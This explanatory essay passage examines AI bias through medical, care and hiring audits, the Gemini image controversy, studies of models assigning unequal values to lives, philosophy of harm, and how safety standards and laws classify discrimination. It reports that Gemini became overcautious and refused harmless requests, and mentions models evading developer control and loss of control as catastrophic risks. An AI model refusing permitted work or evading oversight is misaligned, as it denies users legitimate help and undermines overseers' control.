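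A newer audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), found much less bias. It tested 17 models in 24 configurations on cases of acute, chronic and cancer pain, varying the patient's race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Pain ratings were almost identical across groups, but the study could not rule out sizeable differences in opioid decisions. The choice of model made a far larger difference than race or sex. For a white man with the same symptoms, one configuration selected the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

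Audits of this kind need a baseline because models often change their answers even when the case stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a test in which six models reversed their answers in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated requests. In their own earlier work on triage, swapping the patient's sex changed 9.9% to 43.8% of answers, depending on the model, but the share due to bias can't be determined without a baseline.

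Bias can also affect what a human decision-maker reads. Care services already use language models to summarise case notes. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) examined the risk using the records of 617 older people from a London council. Rickman made a male and a female version of each record and had several models summarise both. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 did not differ by gender on any measure. Those by Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and more often played down women's needs. In one pair, the man was described as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as coping independently despite her limitations. A social worker who read only the summaries might reasonably give the man more help. Both models date from 2024 and have since been replaced, and the study doesn't show which models councils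 use. But it shows that a council could have avoided this bias by testing models before choosing one.

### Overcorrection

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and they tend to exaggerate what is typical. In 2023, Bloomberg asked Stable Diffusion, a popular generator, for pictures of judges. About 3% showed women, although 34% of American judges were women. Developers responded by pushing their models towards more varied results. Google's attempt went wrong in February 2024, when users asked its Gemini chatbot for historical scenes and got Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It brought the feature back that August, at first for paying users.

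Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The failure occurred in a product in public use rather than in a laboratory test. It was bias by the ordinary standard of accuracy, as were the missing women judges. Hiring models that prefer Black or female applicants over others with identical qualifications are also biased. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that American employment law protects white and male applicants on the same terms as everyone else.

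The US government later used Gemini's images to justify restricting which models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its stated reasons are that people will rely on AI for information, so the answers must be reliable, and that developers have sacrificed accuracy to diversity, equity and inclusion. Its examples include images that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders, and a model that would celebrate the achievements of other races but not those of white people. Federal agencies may now buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not regulate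 the private market, but a company that sells to the government has a reason to build one model for all its customers that meets the order's requirements.

Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, replied that the government was using its spending to push companies towards its own opinions. The order demands neutrality but singles out DEI as the ideology to remove, and it treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as suspect concepts. A developer might therefore stop testing for racial gaps to avoid trouble. Complete neutrality may also be unattainable, according to a comparison of 19 models cited in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*. The comparison found that the models' ideology varied with their country of origin.

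The order correctly treats a false picture of history as a defect, whatever the motive behind it. But all its examples err in the same direction, and a generator that draws almost no women judges is also inaccurate. A buyer who wanted truthful models would have to measure errors in both directions, which requires audits that developers may now be nervous about running.

### Unequal values for lives

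Tuning may also leave preferences that nobody intended. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes, such as saving a number of people from one country or a number from another. They fitted each outcome with an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of choosing A over B is Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For each country, they then fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

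U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, then n lives in the first are worth one in the second when n = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a). In GPT-4o's rankings, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Chinese lives ranked above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones.

The formula can turn a modest preference into a very high ratio. If a is 1, a difference of 2.3 in b gives a ratio of 10 to 1. If the model's choices depended half as much on the number of lives, a would be 0.5 and the same difference would give a ratio of 100 to 1. A high ratio may therefore partly reflect choices that depend little on the number of lives.

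The question was also ambiguous because it didn't state that the people in the option not chosen would die. A model asked which outcome it preferred could therefore take it as a choice between two pieces of good news. In one informal rerun that made the deaths explicit, GPT-4o's ratio fell from about six American lives per Japanese life to under two.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on similar choices placed inside everyday tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.5 times the smallest. A shift of that size would not by itself eliminate a tenfold gap, but it makes any single figure hard to take literally.

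It is also unclear whether these rankings affect anything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of new choices. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked high, or one it had ranked low, if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece was written for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work 77% of the time. This is good evidence that the rankings don't motivate effort, but a bias could still affect advice. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations.

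The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* still uses this method. It makes models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 choose which of two countries they trust more, or would rather see gain influence, and excludes refusals. A model that usually declined to choose would therefore still receive a ranking, based on the few times it answered. The triage and pain audits are closer to a decision about whose life to save. They found no clear gaps, but they varied only race and sex and did not test nationality.

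## What kind of harm a biased decision does

Bias is a property of a model or of the system built around it and appears only across many decisions, while harm happens to a person. Someone who calls biased AI harmful may mean that bias matters because it can cause harm. On this reading, a model's bias harms a person when she loses something, such as a loan, that she would have had if the model had met the standard it departs from. The speaker may instead mean that treating someone unequally without a good enough justification harms that person in itself, whatever happens to her afterwards.

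The two readings give very different counts of how many people were harmed. The invented bank refused 140 of the 700 people in group B who would have repaid, an error rate of 20%, against 10% in group A. Suppose that equal error rates are the right standard and that a better model could have achieved 10% in both groups. That model would have refused only 70 reliable applicants in B. If bias is a cause of harm, it harmed about 70 people, though nobody can say which of the 140 they were. If unequal treatment is itself the harm, the bank harmed all 700, including the 560 who got their loans, because each of them ran twice the risk of being wrongly refused that a similar person in A did.

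The larger count depends on comparing people, whereas a cyclist's broken leg is a harm however anyone else fares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some people think fairness itself depends on how an algorithm assesses one person or group relative to another. But the bank could end the unequal treatment by wrongly refusing another 80 people in group A, which is known as levelling down. Someone who thinks unequal treatment is a harm can reply that this removes one harm by adding another, so they need not recommend it. Still, the example suggests that inequality can't be the only thing wrong with the refusals.

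### Lost loans, stereotypes and poorer service

In a 2017 conference paper, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harm. A decision does allocative harm when it deprives someone of a good, an opportunity or liberty, as a refused loan or a wrongful arrest does. A system does representational harm when what it says or shows demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. For example, an image generator that almost never depicts judges as women does representational harm, even if no woman loses a job as a result.

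*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review by Shelby and colleagues, adds poorer quality of service, which occurs when developers tune a system for the users they have in mind and it works less well for others. The review also covers damage to relations between people and to society, such as growing inequality. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) divides poorer service into alienation, extra effort and lost benefit. For example, someone whose dialect a voice assistant handles badly might repeat a request three times, give up, and conclude that its developers hadn't considered people like her.

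These labels reveal little about how bad a harm is, since "poorer service" covers both the repeated request and a missed tumour. They also overlap, as Shelby and colleagues accept. A care summary that plays down a woman's needs, as some of Gemma's did, misrepresents her and may also deprive her of help. The labels are still useful. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, recommends naming the particular harm because a vague phrase like "algorithmic bias" can obscure how serious the consequences are and who bears them.

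### Worse off, or wronged

On a widely held philosophical account, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If w₁ is how well her life goes with the event and w₀ how well it would have gone without it, then

harm = w₀ − w₁

whenever this is positive. This is the counterfactual account, and much depends on what "otherwise" means. Suppose the bank's model replaced clerks who used to refuse 30% of the reliable applicants in group B, or 210 people. Compared with the clerks, the model spares 70 people a mistaken refusal. Compared with the better model, it costs 70 people a loan. A claim of harm therefore needs a stated alternative, much as a claim of bias needs a stated standard. If the bank could have had the better model at a reasonable price, that seems the fairer comparison, because the clerks' mistakes are no excuse for repeating some of them.

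An act can also wrong someone without making her worse off. A lodger who secretly reads his landlady's diary and puts it back may never affect her life, but she would still have a complaint against him. Deborah Hellman, in her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that it treats them as less than moral equals. In her view, whether an act demeans depends on its meaning in its social setting and on the standing of the people involved, not on the discriminator's intentions or the victim's feelings. A school that seats pupils by race may give every child as good a chair as one that seats them by surname, but seating by race demeans some of them because of the history of segregation. This account suits algorithms fairly well, since a model has no intentions to examine.

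Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off, and that a loss matters more if it falls on someone already badly off. This harm-based account can include much of what concerns Hellman, because humiliation and the fear of another refusal make a life go worse. The two accounts differ in cases where these effects are missing.

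Suppose a bank's program, like the one at St George's, deducts points for an applicant's foreign surname, but the bank would have refused her anyway because she earns less than its minimum income for any loan. The deduction doesn't change the decision, so on the counterfactual account it does her no harm. Most people would still think she had a complaint, and American employment law partly supports them. A worker who proves that race was a motivating factor in a decision has shown an unlawful practice even if the employer would have decided the same way without it, but in that case the court can't award the worker damages or the job. Lippert-Rasmussen's side can answer that the rule should be banned because it harms other applicants, who do earn enough. That is a good explanation of why the bank should drop the rule, but a weaker one of why this applicant has a grievance of her own.

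The counterfactual account has trouble with a harder version of the case, in which a biased model and a biased clerk would each have blocked her application. Neither made a difference alone, so on this account neither harmed her, although together they clearly did. The usual solution is to assess the two causes jointly. This is sensible for a deployed system anyway, since the same bank uses the model and employs the clerk.

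Suppose a language model writes a slur into a log file, and a server deletes the file overnight before anyone reads it. Nobody is worse off. Hellman's account doesn't require a hurt reader, but it does require an act with a social meaning, and text with no audience probably has none. An engineer would call this a near miss. The developer should still fix it, because it is evidence of what the system may write when somebody is reading.

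If an insurer's pricing model overcharges a million members of group B by $20 a year each, then under the counterfactual account, this is a million tiny harms, worth $20 million in total. Philosophers disagree about whether the total determines how serious the harm is. In 1998, T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment in a television station, in great pain, whom nobody can free without interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many viewers would miss part of the game. By the same reasoning, a million losses of $20 might be less serious than one family losing its home. The argument is more convincing for a few minutes of football than for money, because $20 million is a real transfer from group B to the insurer, and some of those paying can't spare $20. Hardly any members would notice the overcharge or think it worth a lawsuit, so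 this sort of error can last a long time.

### One arbitrary rule, many refusals

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask whether an applicant can complain that a refusal was arbitrary. If she means that the decision was unpredictable, they reply that people have no general right to predictable employers, though an employer who has advertised its criteria may owe it to applicants to use them. If she means that the decision followed no rule, the complaint hardly applies to an algorithm. Most plausibly, she means that the tool serves the lender's or employer's own aims badly by turning away people who would have repaid or worked well. But then she is claiming that the lender owes it to her to pursue its own profits more efficiently, and it is hard to see why it would.

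Creel and Hellman conclude that a single arbitrary refusal does not wrong anybody, except in special settings such as criminal justice. An applicant arbitrarily refused a loan may be much worse off without it, and so harmed without being wronged, which is the reverse of the case of the woman with the foreign surname. Refusing people because of their race does wrong them, but not because it is arbitrary, since using race is wrong even when it is a statistically useful predictor.

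Creel and Hellman judge a rule differently when many employers use it. A model trained on too little data can learn a pattern that is only a coincidence. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in a training set all happened to default on their loans. The model might then refuse every Williams graduate, however reliable. Those graduates could borrow elsewhere if only one lender used the model, but not if every lender did. Creel and Hellman cite a report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same vendor, HireVue, to screen applicants, and they expect models from rival vendors to make similar mistakes when trained on similar data. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that being shut out in this way is also called "algorithmic blackballing".

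They argue that excluding someone from most of the jobs or loans in a market is serious enough to need a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, since it doesn't even serve the companies that use it, and an accurate rule may not have enough. A model can exclude people this way and still meet every common standard of group fairness, because those standards compare averages and the same few people can lose every time. Discrimination law doesn't treat one person as a group, so a model could shut someone out of a whole industry without being biased against any group.

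To reduce the problem, Creel and Hellman recommend choosing at random between models that are about equally good. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and one model finds all of them except Juan while another finds all except Alice. The example can be extended to five employers and ten models, each of which misses a different qualified person. If all five employers use the model that misses Juan, he gets five mistaken refusals and the other nine qualified people get none. If each employer picks a model at random, there are still five mistaken refusals, but Juan's chance of getting all of them is one in 100,000. A safety assessment that only counted mistakes would show no improvement. Random choice would do little for people whom all the models score too low, and these are likely to include groups that the training data misrepresent.

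Creel and Hellman's central claim is that exclusion from many opportunities is wrong unless someone can justify it. They don't argue for it in full, but they point out that several theories of justice would support it, including those that value personal freedom and those that give priority to the worst off. It is also unclear who owes the justification when no employer has done anything wrong alone. The counterfactual account helps a little. A refusal does an applicant little harm if four other employers would take her, but it may shut her out of a career if they would all refuse, so each employer does more harm because the others would refuse her too. No employer could see this in its own records, though a shared vendor such as pymetrics could.

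### Putting discrimination on a scale of severity

Safety assessors commonly rank harms by likelihood and severity. Allocative harms can fit such a scale with some effort. If each of the bank's 70 extra refusals pushes a family into a loan that costs $500 more, the loss is $35,000 for every 2,000 applicants. Representational harms have no natural unit. Courts do award money for humiliation, but for most claims under the Civil Rights Act, Congress has capped the combined total of such awards and punitive damages at between $50,000 and $300,000. The cap depends on the employer's size rather than the severity of the humiliation.

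In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared discrimination with 23 other risks on a single scale. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about; 100 claimed expertise in unfair discrimination and 89 in unequal performance across groups. For each risk, they divided 100 points between five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

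The levels had definitions for ten types of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
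| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Systemic oppression worldwide |

The scale puts the cyclist's broken leg on the same level as systemic discrimination, though few people would consider them equally bad. Its column for differential treatment describes how entrenched a practice is, but not how many people it affects or how much they lose. The insurer that overcharges a million people could therefore be rated in three ways. Each $20 loss is negligible, the $20 million total is substantial, and the unequal treatment might be minor. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied, so the rating would be "substantial". A high rating for discrimination may therefore reflect the money or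 lives that could be lost, and it reveals little about how bad the expert thought unequal treatment was in itself.

The five risks with the highest average severity, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Unfair discrimination and unequal performance were not among them. Even with cost-effective mitigations, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, and the others, including both forms of bias, between 5% and 10%. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and neither form of bias was in the top five.

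MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* averages the severity levels, weighted by the probability experts give each one. If they put 20% on level 1, 30% on each of levels 2 and 3, 15% on level 4 and 5% on level 5, the average is 2.55. This treats the steps between levels as equal, but each step up in the financial column multiplies the loss about a hundredfold. A risk that is certain to be substantial (level 3) scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of being negligible (level 1) or catastrophic (level 5). The first would cost at most $100 million, while the expected cost of the second would be at least $50 billion. A difference of a few hundredths between two risks' scores therefore means very little.

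The probabilities are also doubtful. The experts gave a 5% chance of catastrophe from unfair discrimination, but they had no record of past catastrophes of this kind to work from. To reach $100 billion, discrimination by AI would have to cost, for example, ten million people $10,000 each. That is conceivable worldwide, and the audits in hiring and policing can't rule it out, because they counted decisions and errors instead of losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and that worried experts may have been more likely to take part. They say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which would allow a true figure of 0.5% where the experts said 5%. Comparing the risks is also difficult because different people rated each one, and someone who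 has spent a career on a problem may rate it as more severe than an outsider would.

The written comments show that experts interpreted the harm differently. One expected discrimination in hiring, credit, healthcare and criminal justice to cause substantial harm with a probability of 70% and severe harm with 30%, which averages 3.3. Another included governments that deliberately use AI against minorities, and expected deaths. A third, commenting on unequal performance, asked whether the study meant harm in absolute terms or compared with a world without AI. This expert gave the example of a statistical formula that estimates kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain patients, who then miss out on transplants, and the expert supposed that dozens to hundreds might die each year as a result. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance wouldn't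 cover. Compared with an accurate test for everyone, the formula would be deadly, but compared with no test at all it might save lives. Two experts who agreed on all the facts could therefore have rated the formula at opposite ends of the scale if they used different comparisons.

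## What "safety" covers, and where bias falls

Two people can agree on every measured disparity and still disagree about whether bias is a safety problem, because they define "safety" differently. Engineers who certify machinery mostly exclude harms such as a lost job or a slur, as do many researchers who worry about AI escaping human control. Others use "safety" to mean protection from any harm an AI system does. A safety assessor who rates the severity of a lost job or a slur has already assumed that safety covers such harms.

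### Three senses of the word

The engineering sense of safety is the most exact. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define it in *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, their joint guidance for committees that write safety standards. Guide 51 counts only injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment, as harm. Risk combines the probability of such harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What is tolerable depends on the context and on "the current values of society". A kitchen knife can therefore be safe even though people cut themselves with knives every day. Guide 51 advises committees to avoid the word "safety" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because the public tends to take "safe" to mean free from all hazards.

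IEC 61508, a standard for electronic systems that guard against danger, has a narrower definition. A basic guide to it by IEC (2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to health. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it leads to one of these. The guide's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Engineers first identify the hazard, which is that someone lifts the cover to clean the blade. They then require a switch to cut the power and apply a brake once the cover is 5 mm open, so that the blade stops within a second. Last, they choose one of four reliability levels, based on how bad an injury could be and how often people lift the cover. The example requires level 2, which for a function in frequent use means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A draft third edition of the standard's definitions,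 IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for artificial intelligence.

In the catastrophic sense, safety means preventing very large or irreversible harm from highly capable AI. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) collects statements of this view, including the European Network for AI Safety's description of its subject as "the safeguarding of humanity from uncontrollable AI scenarios". California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models), signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

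In the broad sense, AI safety means preventing or reducing any harm from AI systems, including discrimination. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged the government to adopt an "expansive" definition of AI safety. Fearnley and Habli report that the institute sorted the harms into accidents, misuse, damage to social and political structures, and harms in the making of AI, such as poor working conditions. Its examples of accidents included both self-driving car crashes and discriminatory hiring algorithms. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini gave the simplest version in 2025, counting a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems.

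### A car, a hiring model and a chatbot

The table applies each sense to three cases of bias.

| Case | Engineering sense | Catastrophic sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car fails to detect a dark-skinned pedestrian | Yes, if the risk is not tolerable | No | Yes |
| A hiring model has an adverse impact on Black applicants | No | No | Yes, if it harms them |
| A chatbot gives a demeaning reply about a user's religion | Rarely | No | Yes |

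The car is an easy case for engineers because a collision injures someone. Safety concerns risk, so the car can be unsafe before it hits anyone. The pedestrian's skin tone also matters because some detectors have proved less accurate for darker skin, and an average can hide the difference. Suppose a regulator tolerates two collisions per million crossings, and a car hits light-skinned people at a rate of one per million and dark-skinned people at four per million. If one pedestrian in ten has dark skin, the average is 1.3 and the car passes, although its rate for dark-skinned pedestrians is twice the limit. A careful engineer should catch this, because Guide 51 tells designers to identify the people a product affects and evaluate the risk to each affected group. If the two rates were 0.5 and 1, the car would be safe for everybody by the same limit. A dark-skinned pedestrian could still object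 to facing twice the risk, but her objection would be to unfairness rather than to a lack of safety in this sense.

A hiring model with adverse impact keeps people out of jobs, which is neither an injury nor damage to property. Long unemployment can harm a person's health, and Guide 51 allows for long-term health consequences, but by that reasoning a rise in interest rates would also be a safety failure. The engineering sense of safety does cover some biased decisions, such as those of the care-management model that predicted costs and the inaccurate pulse oximeters, which put patients' health at risk. IEC's examples of safety-related systems include decision-support tools whose errors affect safety. A mistake in choosing a label can therefore be a safety failure in a hospital even if the same mistake would not be one in a bank.

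According to Fearnley and Habli, engineers have traditionally counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as a safety harm, but not milder distress. One demeaning reply would rarely cause such severe injury. It is still a safety matter in the broad sense, though perhaps a very small one.

None of these cases is a catastrophe by itself, though Saeri and colleagues' severity scale allows that discrimination could in principle become one. But people who use "safety" in the catastrophic sense usually have in mind particular ways a disaster could happen, as well as how large it would be. A hiring model that unfairly rejected a million people would not meet California's definition, because each rejection would be a separate decision and none would damage property.

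### How the word widened

Fearnley and Habli argue that the engineering sense came first and that people working on AI have since stretched it. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who proposed in 2016 that words for harm tend to broaden over time. A word widens horizontally when people apply it to a new kind of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder cases of the same kind. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" to mean children's repeated, deliberate aggression towards someone with less power. The word later widened horizontally to include behaviour by adults at work and people online, and vertically to include unintended or one-off acts.

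According to Fearnley and Habli, "safety" has widened horizontally to cover systemic injustice, such as biased hiring and lending or damage to democracy, and existential risk, the possibility that AI ends human civilisation or permanently ruins its prospects. It has also widened vertically, mostly to cover mental health, and researchers now propose testing chatbots for offensive language and for their effect on users' mood. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this widening to the technology. A nuclear power station had well-defined boundaries and failed in ways engineers largely understood, while a chatbot talks to millions of people about anything and can affect them in ways no earlier machine could.

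This account is awkward for anyone who thinks that only the other camp has changed the meaning of "safety". A researcher who complains that bias has been added to AI safety may be working on existential risk, which by this account is just as recent an addition. The claim about existential risk is open to question, though, because killing everybody is an injury to health on the largest possible scale, so extinction seems to fit the engineering definition. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value, which engineers never covered. Their reply holds for some scenarios, but not for the ones people fear most.

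The paper also quotes writers rather than counting how they used the word in different years. The quotations show that people now use "safety" in all these ways, but they are weaker evidence of how usage changed. Someone starting from the everyday meaning of safety, which was never limited to machinery, might see less creep.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether this widening of "safety" is progress. They think it may lead developers to consider more kinds of harm and to state more clearly which ones they have dealt with when they argue that a system is safe. They also think it has caused disputes over what the field is for. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli advise people to say which meaning they have in mind.

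### Agencies and official reports

The American standards agency NIST, which also runs the face-recognition tests, treats safety and bias separately. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe" and "fair, with harmful bias managed". NIST's description of a safe system is close to Guide 51's, since it concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment. NIST uses "trustworthy" as the general term, much as other people use "safe" in its broad sense. A company that followed the framework would therefore have to consider bias whether or not anyone called it a safety problem. Listing bias separately has not kept it out of politics. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

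Britain at first used "safety" in the broad sense. A government discussion paper for the 2023 summit grouped the risks of AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, with bias and representational harm in the first group. A 2024 text that Fearnley and Habli quote also included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the "safety-relevant properties" that the country's new AI Safety Institute would examine.

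In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They had not found that biased systems were harmless, and other public bodies went on dealing with bias. One of these was the National Physical Laboratory, which published its test of the police face-recognition program that December. But the face-recognition case also shows the risk of dividing the work, since the data protection regulator heard about the bias late.

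The *International AI Safety Report* has narrowed in a similar way. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the experts who write it. The first full edition, in January 2025, divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bias had its own section under malfunctions, between unreliable systems and loss of control. The February 2026 edition kept the three groups but concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems, and it had no separate section on bias. Dropping the section is defensible given that focus, since algorithmic discrimination was already well documented, but a minister who reads only the latest edition will learn much less about bias.

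### Europe's product-safety law

The European Union's AI Act covers both bias and physical danger but doesn't call both of them safety. It aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated* that the rules for "high-risk" systems follow the EU's model for product safety, which also governs toys and medical devices. The company that develops a system must identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them to an acceptable level, document its work and show that the system conforms before putting it on the market. The first draft of the article on risk management did not mention fundamental rights, which the member states' governments added in 2022.

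Models that screen job applicants or score people for credit are high-risk under the Act, so the invented bank would have to comply with its requirements. Driverless cars are covered mainly by separate EU law on vehicle approval. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk, and its developer's main duty is to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Act's product-safety procedure therefore applies more directly to the hiring model, which engineers would not call a safety problem, than to the car.

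Meding thinks this procedure fits discrimination badly. Product-safety law sets requirements that a manufacturer must meet before a sale, while discrimination law protects a person who has been treated unfairly. The Act's main rule on bias requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. It does not define "bias", and it regulates biased outputs directly only in systems that keep learning after release, where those outputs could become new training data. The rule could therefore miss a badly chosen target, like the care-management model's. A developer also may not know how a customer will use the model, so a test before sale can miss a disparity that arises from one employer's choice of threshold.

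Safety engineering and fundamental rights law differ more deeply over what counts as acceptable. An engineer can set a tolerable rate of brake failures, but courts have to weigh fundamental rights case by case, and Meding doubts that anyone can quantify them. It would sound odd for a bank to certify that its lending involved an acceptable amount of racial discrimination. The difference is smaller for indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, because the law permits a neutral rule that disadvantages a group if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. Judges applying that test also decide how much disadvantage to accept, although they don't do so by multiplying probability by severity.

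The critique is right about the Act's emphasis but can be overstated. People can complain to a regulator, and anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role. Public bodies, and some private users such as banks that score people for credit, must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Older discrimination laws also still apply, and they don't require a claimant to prove intent. As Meding suggests, the two kinds of law could complement each other. A rejected applicant can seldom find out that a model is biased, but a developer required to test and document its data has at least created a record.

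Most of this has not taken effect yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for uses such as hiring and credit will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how developers should manage quality, and were still working on the others.

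### What triggers a developer's framework

The companies that build the most capable models publish their own safety frameworks, which mostly use "safety" in the catastrophic sense. These frameworks set thresholds in advance. For instance, if a model becomes able to give serious help with a biological weapon, the company must add certain protections before releasing it. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, report that the frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set no threshold for discrimination, so a model could serve Black users much worse than white users in housing or employment without the framework requiring the company to act.

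They name two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA's framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory ethics committee review. Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

A company may study bias even when no catastrophic-risk threshold covers it, as OpenAI did when it tested how ChatGPT responds to users' names. Thresholds suit some risks better than others. Before anyone uses a model, its developer can test whether it can plan a cyberattack, but whether it discriminates in hiring depends partly on the employer's prompt and cut-off. Still, a developer could set a limit on a standard test, such as an impact ratio of 0.8 on a fixed set of job applications. Without such a limit, a company may publish a poor result on a bias test and release the model anyway, whereas it has promised in advance not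 to release a model after a bad enough result on a weapons test.

### What researchers publish as safety

Silva and Oduro also measured how the research literature divides these subjects. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. A language model sorted each paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and a second version of the model checked and coded the safety and ethics papers. The table compares these two groups.

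| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Share of all accepted papers, 2020 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Share of all accepted papers, 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them in passing, and none named Black communities. Race was a main or substantial topic in about 6% of the ethics papers. At that rate, roughly 130 of the safety papers would have covered race in that depth, instead of two.

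Much of this gap follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro took their definition of safety from the companies' frameworks and from research agendas in the field, so it covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They classed papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless the papers treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They acknowledge that this makes their finding that research on race counts as ethics "partly true by construction", and say they don't rest their argument on it. Under the broad sense of safety, all 6,408 papers in the two groups would arguably be about safety, and 254 of them, or 4%, focus on race.

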